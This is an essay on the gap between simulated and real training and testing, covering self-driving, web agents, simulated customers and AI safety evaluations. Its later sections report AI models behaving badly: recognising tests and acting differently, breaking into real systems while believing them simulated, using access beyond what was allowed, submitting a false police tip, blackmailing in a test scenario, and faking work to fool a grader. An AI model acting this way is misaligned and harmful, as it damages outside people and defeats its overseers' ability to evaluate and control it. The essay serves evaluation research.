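Waymo adapts the same large model to create its Driver, simulator and Critic. Suppose this model wrongly predicts that cyclists will stop whenever a car edges out of a side street. The simulated cyclists would then stop, the Driver would learn to edge out, and the Critic might not flag the mistake because it makes the same prediction. Waymo recognizes part of this danger, and says that without a strong Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But a Critic built from the same model may share its mistakes. Waymo also has more independent safeguards, including an onboard system that checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws and, most importantly, a very large record of real driving.

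*World Engine* shows that results are hard to interpret when training and testing share a simulator. On its public benchmark, the researchers tried several kinds of further training, then tested each model in the same simulator on 288 rare scenes it hadn't trained on. Success meant driving for four seconds without hitting anything or leaving the road. They also scored the models' planned paths on recorded rare scenes, without letting the plans affect what happened next.

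| Further training | Success in the simulator | Progress score in the simulator | Score on recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| Recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| Simulated replays | 87.2% | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| Simulation with learned traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 59.8 |

Training on simulated replays made the model much better at avoiding failure, but its progress fell by nearly a third, so it probably failed less partly because it drove slowly. Training with learned traffic avoided that loss and produced the highest success rate. On the recorded scenes, however, it scored barely higher than training on recordings alone (59.8 against 59.2), so its clear advantage appeared only in the simulator used for training. That advantage could still be real, because scores on recorded scenes don't measure how well a car responds once other drivers react to it. Testing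 the same models in an unrelated simulator would help to settle this.

Waabi's paired tests offer some protection because they compare the simulator with real driving. But training can lead new software into situations that earlier versions never reached, where the simulator may be less accurate. Waabi would therefore have to repeat the tests for each major version and include some situations where the new software drives differently from the old.

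## Do language-model agents trained in artificial environments do as well in real work?

Language-model agents also learn in simulators, which their developers usually call environments. An agent is a language model that does a task in steps, such as running a command or clicking on a web page, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Agents trained on copies of websites also get better at using live ones, but in the most detailed comparison they improved far less on the live sites than on the copies. Training has worked much better in programming and mathematics, and there are several competing explanations for why.

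### Tasks, environments and verifiers

In *From RL to IRL*, Amazon AGI Lab researcher Mishra (2026) divides the training setup into a task, an environment that safely carries out the agent's actions, and a verifier that scores the result. The agent is the policy, the environment is the simulator, and the verifier supplies the reward.

| Work | Simulator | Reward | What can differ in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
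| Programming | An isolated copy of a code repository | The code passes its tests | What the user wanted |
| Formal proof | Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check | Lean accepts the proof | Very little |
| Websites and office software | A working copy with its own database | The right entries changed, or the answer is correct | Layout, advertisements, delays, other people |

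In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model makes $G$ attempts at each task, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Leaving out a scaling step, the comparison for attempt $i$, which earns reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mishra therefore recommends tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

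Copying a website takes more work than copying a code repository. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) first record people using the real site. A coding agent then writes a working copy, and people review it over three to five rounds. After each attempt at a task, a program lists the database rows that changed, a language model checks them against the task, and the database resets. A live email service can't be used this way, because a mistaken message would reach a real person.

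### Lee's explanation for uneven progress

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that the sim-to-real gap explains why AI has advanced so unevenly. Go, programming languages and Lean all have precise rules, so a training environment can match the real task almost exactly. But nearly every white-collar profession involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt these professions in 2027 or 2028.

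The first half of this argument is convincing. Lean is a real proof checker, and mathematicians use the same program. There is therefore no reality gap in whether a proof is valid, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Developers of coding agents also find people harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users as well as in simulated environments. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and they can't show how much simulated users had limited the model, because it received extra training as well as more realistic feedback.

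Go, programming and formal proof all have accurate environments and results that a program can check, so fast progress in these fields doesn't show which advantage mattered more. Copied websites are a useful comparison because a program can check many of the results even though the environment is only approximately accurate.

### From copied websites to live ones

Awadallah and colleagues copied four sites that appear in WebVoyager, a test on live websites. They trained a model on successful attempts in the copies, then tested it on the originals. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent copied sites from screenshots at an average cost of $3.60 each. The researchers trained two small models on 97 of the copies and tested them on other, live sites in Online-Mind2Web. Microsoft's *Echoverse* trained a model in twelve artificial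 environments, mostly copies of applications that require a login, such as email and banking.

| Study and model | Live test | Without the copies | With the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awadallah and colleagues | Four WebVoyager sites | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Chae and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| Microsoft | WebVoyager | 66.5% | 71.5% |
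| Microsoft | Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% | 43.4% |

All five results improved. Awadallah and colleagues' percentages imply a test of about 150 tasks, so the gain is about 15 tasks, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Their model also trained on more data than the one it was compared with, so the gain may not be due entirely to the copies' resemblance to the real sites.

Microsoft's model improved much more in the copies, where its score rose 30.6 points, from 36.5% to 67.1%. The live gains of 5.0 and 2.9 points are about a sixth and a tenth of that. Part of the difference arises because the live tests mostly involve browsing public sites, while the training mostly involved changing records in private applications. When Microsoft added its copy of a code-hosting service to the training, success on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, though that is probably only two more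 tasks.

None of these studies reports a strict performance gap, which would require running the same agent on the same tasks in both the copy and the original. Microsoft's model scored higher on live WebVoyager (71.5%) than in the copies (67.1%), but only because the tasks were different.

Chae and colleagues write that the gap is much smaller for websites than for robots when a copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully. This is plausible, since a website has no friction or mass to simulate. But they base the claim on an experiment with copies of sites in WebArena, which is itself an artificial test environment, so the experiment shows transfer from one artificial environment to another. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) finds that checking artificial sites for faults before training improves transfer, but its largest gains were also in artificial environments, WebShop and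 MiniWoB++.

The live results in the table also come from agents trained by imitating successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning. Microsoft continued training with reinforcement learning, which raised the score on new tasks from 58% to 69%, but it reports that result only for the copies.

### What makes a copy useful

A copy of a website has to reproduce both how its pages look and what happens after each action. Microsoft compared training on short, self-contained tasks with training on longer tasks in which early choices affect later ones. On the live version of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the short tasks left the success rate unchanged at 48%, while the longer tasks raised it to 65%. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the short tasks lowered the success rate from 80% to 75%, while the longer tasks raised it to 85%.

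More practice in the same copies soon stops helping. When Microsoft increased the number of training examples from 6,400 to 20,000, scores in the copies kept rising slightly, but the WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%) and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more kinds of environment worked better. In the block-pushing study, extra data from one simulator also eventually stopped raising the robots' success rate.

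Faults in a copied website can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. In Microsoft's copy of a holiday-rental site, a broken control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering, so an agent trained on that version would have received no reward for them. Repairing the control raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley has pointed out that training on copied interfaces transfers better to some services than to open public sites. This is probably because services such as a company's accounting software have no advertisements and look much the same to every user. But transfer to these services is also the hardest to measure, because every test would change real accounts.

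### What live sites add

*WebForge* (2026) points out that artificial sites usually lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, and so make agents look more robust than they are. Mishra describes an early training run in which an agent had to enter an expense and submit it. The agent typed the correct amount, but its login had expired, so it guessed passwords until the account locked. Training systems often restart after an error, so the agent never practices recovering. Mishra recommends making such errors part of the task and rewarding the agent for handing control back to the user when appropriate.

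Many live sites also block automated visitors. Microsoft's trained model scored 71.5% on WebVoyager through a hosted browser that avoids many of these blocks, but 55.6% without it. The 16-point difference is about three times the gain from training in the copies. Chae and colleagues left out tasks on sites that block agents, which reduced their test from 300 tasks to 220.

A low score on live sites can have causes other than a sim-to-real gap. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live sites, such as making purchases and applying for jobs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3%, far below its scores in artificial environments, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. But in Awadallah and colleagues' setup, GPT-5.4 completed 83.4% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, which also uses live sites. The difference must come mostly from the tasks and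 the software around the model. Agents mainly look for information in Online-Mind2Web but have to submit it in ClawBench, where some refused or stopped before the last step.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, video and product design. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented a newer model that scored 41.3%.

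Better models explain only part of the increase. Between the first two results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents better software and added a second agent to criticize the work before submission. Still, a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is evidence against the claim that fast progress is limited to programming and mathematics.

The index is weaker evidence against Lee's main argument. It measures open-ended computer work that involves little interaction with people. Each project arrives as a written brief with input files, so the agent doesn't have to persuade a client or work out what a colleague meant. The agent also uses ordinary design software, which a developer can run in training exactly as it runs in real work.

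### Other explanations for uneven ability

One alternative explanation is that some rewards are hard to define, even when the environment is accurate. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is less clearly defined. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Designing such a test doesn't require a copied website or a simulated colleague, so an inaccurate simulator is unlikely to be the cause of the failure. The difficulty is telling a good test from a bad one automatically.

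The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and set its threshold to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the judge's acceptances were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. An agent trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to produce more fakes.

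However, open-ended work isn't falling further behind on every measure. In the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the Remote Labor Index score rose by 23.4 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, compared with 16.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test.

Agents may also lack context, such as why a company rejected an earlier design. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Missing context could explain some of the gap, although the companies may also have counted tasks differently. Some developers are trying to supply context during training. Scale AI's *Enterprise Atlas*, for example, offers an environment built from three years of anonymized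 records from a game studio with 51 employees.

Another explanation, slow adoption, concerns AI's effects more than its ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's effects on society to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by progress in its capabilities. Narayanan observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, and that the benefits to users are unclear. People still do the work between well-defined tasks. Slow adoption could explain why AI has changed law or architecture less than its test scores suggest, but not why it scores low on some tests.

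### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An agent's automatic score in a copy can be too high because the check is wrong or because the copy is. Let $C$ be the success rate according to the automatic check and $H$ the rate according to human experts. Then

$$C_{\text{copy}}-H_{\text{live}}=\left(C_{\text{copy}}-H_{\text{copy}}\right)+\left(H_{\text{copy}}-H_{\text{live}}\right)$$

The difference between an agent's score in a simulated copy of a site and its success on the live site has two parts, the error in the reward and the simulation gap. Suppose the check that sets the reward passes 80% of an agent's attempts in the copy, while experts pass 55% of the same attempts and 50% when the agent repeats the tasks on the live site. The reward error then accounts for 25 points of the difference and the simulation gap for only five, so making the copy more realistic would help little.

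The other explanations need different comparisons:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation gap | Same tasks in the copy and on the original, graded by experts | The agent does worse on the original |
| Reward that is hard to define | Automatic and expert grades for the same work | The automatic grades are too high, and training on expert grades helps |
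| Missing context | Same agent with and without the company's records | The agent does much better with the records |
| Slow adoption | Agents' and employees' work, judged without knowing whose it is | The agents do as well, but the company's output hardly changes |

A developer could test Lee's claim about people by training one agent with simulated customers and another with real ones, using the same number of conversations and the same expert grading, then testing both on new real customers. If both did about equally well, simulating people would be a smaller obstacle in that job than Lee expects. If the agent trained with simulated customers did much worse, better office software in the training environment wouldn't solve the problem.

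## Do simulated tests show how language models will behave in use?

Developers test language-model agents in simulation to see how well they serve customers and whether they do anything harmful. In customer-service tests, another language model usually plays the customer, and it tends to be easier to deal with than a real person. In safety tests, the model being tested may behave differently because it recognizes that the situation is invented.

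### Language models that play the customer

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer from written instructions. The agent answers it, looks things up in a database and makes changes there. A program then checks whether the database ended up as it should.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. Different people did each of the 165 tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then gave the customer's role to 31 language models in turn. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with a model. Picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates the gap, but the agent did better with most of the general-purpose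 models than with people.

GPT-4o, for example, wrote very differently from real people:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A program counted these by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a real customer may just ask for help with a return. The agent then has less to find out, which is partly why Zhou and colleagues call simulated customers an "easy mode".

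However, the agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. A low score for the agent is therefore not evidence that the simulated customer was realistic.

A model can write unlike a person and still predict the agent's results fairly well. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, compared the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in each group, and averaged the differences. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 did. By the same measure, separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points.

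Simulated customers are less reliable as judges of the service. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, although it rated task completion slightly too low. The automatic check's results also differed from people's judgments. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. People's judgments are limited too, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

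### Which customers the simulation resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with about 340 people from four countries. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The average success rate with simulated customers on these 18 tasks was 50% by design. Each person did four of the tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

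| Participants | Success with people | Average error across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two dialects was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers could easily miss this difference. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

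An average can also hide the simulation's errors on particular tasks. Across the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points below the simulated average. But on the tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

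The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers chose them. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. The drop on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, though it comes from only three tasks.

The choice of simulated customer also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who updated the agent and the simulated customer at the same time could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in the agent.

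Better instructions may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the study's participants, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. This is similar to correcting a robot's simulated score with a few real trials.

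### Why safety tests have an extra problem

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which Anthropic was supposedly about to launch a model that had failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed it. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision and coached her on whistleblowing.

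A robot's policy can also respond differently to simulated and real images, as in the block-pushing experiments, but those differences come from the images and physics, not from information about tests. Language models learn about AI tests during training, so a model may behave well in a test because someone is checking, or badly because nothing in the scenario seems to have real consequences.

Suppose a model treats a situation as artificial with probability $p_{\text{test}}$ in tests and $p_{\text{use}}$ in real use. It acts harmfully at a rate $h_{\text{fake}}$ when it treats the situation as artificial, and $h_{\text{real}}$ when it treats it as real. If the situations are otherwise alike, the difference between its overall rates of harm is

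$$H_{\text{use}}-H_{\text{test}}=(p_{\text{test}}-p_{\text{use}})(h_{\text{real}}-h_{\text{fake}})$$

Suppose a model treats 80% of tests and 20% of real situations as artificial. It acts harmfully in 1% of the situations it treats as artificial and 5% of the others. It will then act harmfully in 1.8% of tests but 4.2% of real situations. This gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same way in both. If the model is more reckless when it treats a situation as artificial, the tests will overstate the danger instead. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well models recognize tests and how much their behavior changes as a result.

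### How often models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone needed the answer for a practical purpose. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers report the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

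The mix of transcripts made the task slightly easier. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agents' work sessions. A rule that called every chat a test and every work session real would score about 0.60, so the mix explains only a small part of the models' success. Models can easily recognize exam questions too, but that does little harm if the exam measures only knowledge.

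The wording of a question can change whether a language model identifies a task as a test. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind the tasks in some programming and office transcripts, it almost always answered that someone wanted practical work done. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a test.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognize a test, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. To measure the latter, developers count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could distinguish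 test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied. This is weak evidence that the models recognize tests, because the classifiers could be detecting ordinary differences in wording.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

The evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several experiments. In one, changing the internal signals associated with being tested also changed the models' safety-related behavior, but by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. In a third, Knecht and colleagues found that such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

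*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the ability to recognize a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. A high score for recognition therefore doesn't show that a model's safety results are wrong. But evaluators may be unable to tell how wrong they are. The paper reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

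### When a model treats the real internet as a simulation

A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one can cause real harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Its reasoning included repeated statements that the environment was simulated.

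Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that a situation is fake is therefore weak evidence that it would behave better in a real one.

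### Reading a bad result

Anthropic then recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. In every run with such actions, the model's reasoning described the environment, or at least the people and organizations in it, as fake.

These results could be an artifact of the setup. Another language model writes the messages from people in the scenario. If those messages sound machine-written, the model being tested could correctly conclude that the scenario is fake. Its behavior would then reveal little about what it would do to real people.

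The results could also be a warning. The task had no permitted solution, and a model may conclude that nothing is real because this gives it a reason to continue. The warning is more convincing for Mythos 5 because it had already done similar things on the real internet. Anthropic considers both explanations possible for the newer models. Rerunning their harmful attempts with stronger evidence that the setting was real would help distinguish them.

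A failure in a simulated test can be useful to know about even if it happens at an unrealistic rate. Anthropic argues that invented scenarios turn abstract risks into specific failures, such as altering records or hiding a code change, which developers can then measure and guard against. This is a good reason to run such tests, but not to treat an 82% failure rate in one scenario as a prediction of how often the model will fail in real use.

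### Reading a good result

A good result can mean that a model is safe, that it recognized the test, or that its developer fixed only the behavior in that scenario. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while the later Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Anthropic blames the original behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil, and says it has removed the behavior from newer models. Newer models may also be better at recognizing the scenario, because it is now famous. New scenarios with the same kind of temptation would be a better test.

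Developers can also check that a scenario can produce a bad result. Anthropic built a simplified copy of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs. That makes the lack of attacks by the other models more informative. Still, the error bar on the 38% suggests about 50 runs. If each of the other models had as many, zero attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

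Good results also apply only to the kinds of situation tested. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behavior as serious as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. The checks could have missed this behavior even if the model hadn't recognized them as tests, because they didn't include the situation.

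### Tests built from real conversations

Starting from real usage can make a test harder for a model to recognize. Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2025. The researchers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The user's messages are real, so they contain no clumsy invented details.

A conversation may retain traces of the original model after some of its messages are replaced. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages, the original model still accounted for about 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. This complicates comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that the models recognize such conversations as tests.

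A more basic limit is that the user can't react to the new reply, just as recorded drivers can't react to a simulated car. Real conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that safety researchers most want to test, and adding one makes the test partly artificial again.

Researchers can instead try to remove the effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

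### What realistic tests can cost

A test on the live internet uses real websites, so it avoids many of the flaws that make a copy recognizable. But the agent's mistakes can then affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described several such cases, some on government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

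Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

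Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*; Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet during a cybersecurity exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

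Cutting off access protects the public but makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. An isolated copy of the web gives them more reason to think this. One compromise would be to show the agent saved copies of real pages and record what it tries to submit without sending it. Such a test could have caught the false murder tip, because the mistake was complete once the agent pressed the button. It would be less useful for longer tasks, where someone has to simulate the website's reply.

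## How important is the gap?

Researchers who disagree about the importance of the sim-to-real gap are often arguing about different claims, and someone can easily be right about one and wrong about another. One researcher may mean that engineers can never close the gap, and another that they don't need to. Others are asking whether simulated data can replace real data, or whether the gap is what keeps useful robots out of homes and factories.

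### The 2020 debates

At the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2020, twelve researchers debated three motions, including "Sim2Real is a waste of time and money". *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the arguments. The organizers assigned each speaker a side, so the arguments don't show what the speakers believed.

The side for the motion called cheap simulation a myth. Simulation alone had cost several thousand dollars for OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand, and the team had needed more than a year of development before its policies worked on the real hand. The other side replied that this was the first attempt at such a complex problem and that costs would fall. Computing has since become much cheaper for some skills, such as walking, but a year of engineers' time costs far more than a few thousand dollars of computing. All the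 speakers agreed that successful transfer took a lot of manual tuning.

The two sides also disagreed about how varied the data could be. A simulator can produce millions of versions of a task, but the side for the motion argued that real data could be more varied and still cheap to collect, for example if researchers rented apartments and let robots explore them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a policy has to work in simulation before it can work in reality. The side for the motion said it doesn't, because a crude simulator can make a task harder than it really is. Open-π0 later always failed in a simulated kitchen sink but nearly always succeeded at the real one, which supports their argument.

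Both sides worried about "Sim2Null", Ken Goldberg's name for research that never leaves the simulator and doesn't generalize to the real world. They partly blamed very easy-to-use simulators. In the panel discussion afterward, where the speakers could give their own opinions, they still advised against automatically rejecting papers without real-world experiments, since simulated benchmarks are repeatable.

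Another motion stated that successful transfer requires accurate simulation. Supporters argued that a robot trained in an inaccurate simulator has to unlearn much of what it learned, and that an accurate simulator can be used for more tasks than a crude one. Opponents answered that accurate models require a lot of resources and are often infeasible. They said that robots have to learn to work with people without simulating an entire human brain, so learning to handle objects may not require detailed simulated physics either.

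### Levine's case for real data

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares substitutes for real robot data to a spork, which is a poor spoon and a poor fork. These substitutes include simulation, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers.

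Levine argues that a robot can learn from a substitute for real data only if its model treats the two alike. A more capable model detects more of the differences, so it learns one behavior for the simulator and another for reality, and less of the simulated practice carries over. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information that a capable model could have used. He therefore recommends using substitutes to supplement real data. One reader objected that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills and then adapt to real opponents. Another suggested that simulated images may improve fast enough that models still can't tell them from real ones.

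The published evidence supports Levine's premise better than his conclusion. In the block-pushing experiments, co-trained policies could distinguish simulated input from real input, and hiding the difference hurt performance when the physics differed. But simulated data still helped those policies greatly. In depth estimation, among networks trained only on rendered images, the larger ones did better on real photographs, the opposite of what his argument suggests. Depth estimation is an easier case, however, because the right answer is the same in a rendered room and a real one, whereas a robot may need to push a real block differently from a simulated one.

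In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine why robots don't learn from simulators as well as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots look for what will be useful in a real plane because they know they will have to fly one. A model trained on both simulated and real data treats them as two separate things to master, more like someone playing a flying game for its own sake. He expects models to make better use of simulation once they have learned from a lot of real data, as language models did with synthetic text.

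Levine also told Patel that experience a system generates for itself can't teach it anything new about the world. Information theory has a precise version of this, the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be the unknown facts about the world, $D$ everything that went into the simulator, including measurements and known physical laws, and $S$ the simulated data. If the simulator has no other source of information about the world, then

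$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. If nobody has measured how a particular hinge sticks, a million simulated doors won't reveal it.

But a robot can lack skill without lacking information. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet a program needs enormous amounts of practice to play well. Levine accepts that simulation is useful for rehearsal and for comparing possible actions. It can therefore help more when a robot lacks practice than when it lacks information. Walking on firm ground seems to require mainly practice, while opening an unfamiliar door also requires information about the door.

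### Practice after imitation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots, like language models, to learn first by imitation from very large datasets and then improve through reinforcement learning. For robots, the reinforcement learning would take place in simulations built from real scenes. Vedder thinks imitation alone will leave robots unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting a robot's mistakes by hand for every new task.

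Like Vedder, Levine wants a robot to start with real data and practice later, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Vedder is confident that the simulator should be a traditional physics engine, while Levine thinks a learned model is probably the most powerful source of synthetic experience, because it may capture fine details that no person could write down.

The main alternative to simulation is practice on real robots, which Zhang and Anwar argue for in *From Generalists to Specialists*. But learning by trial and error can be destructive in a home. In Imbue's *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* (2023), Levine joked that a robot learning this way would first break the window, then the dishes, then itself.

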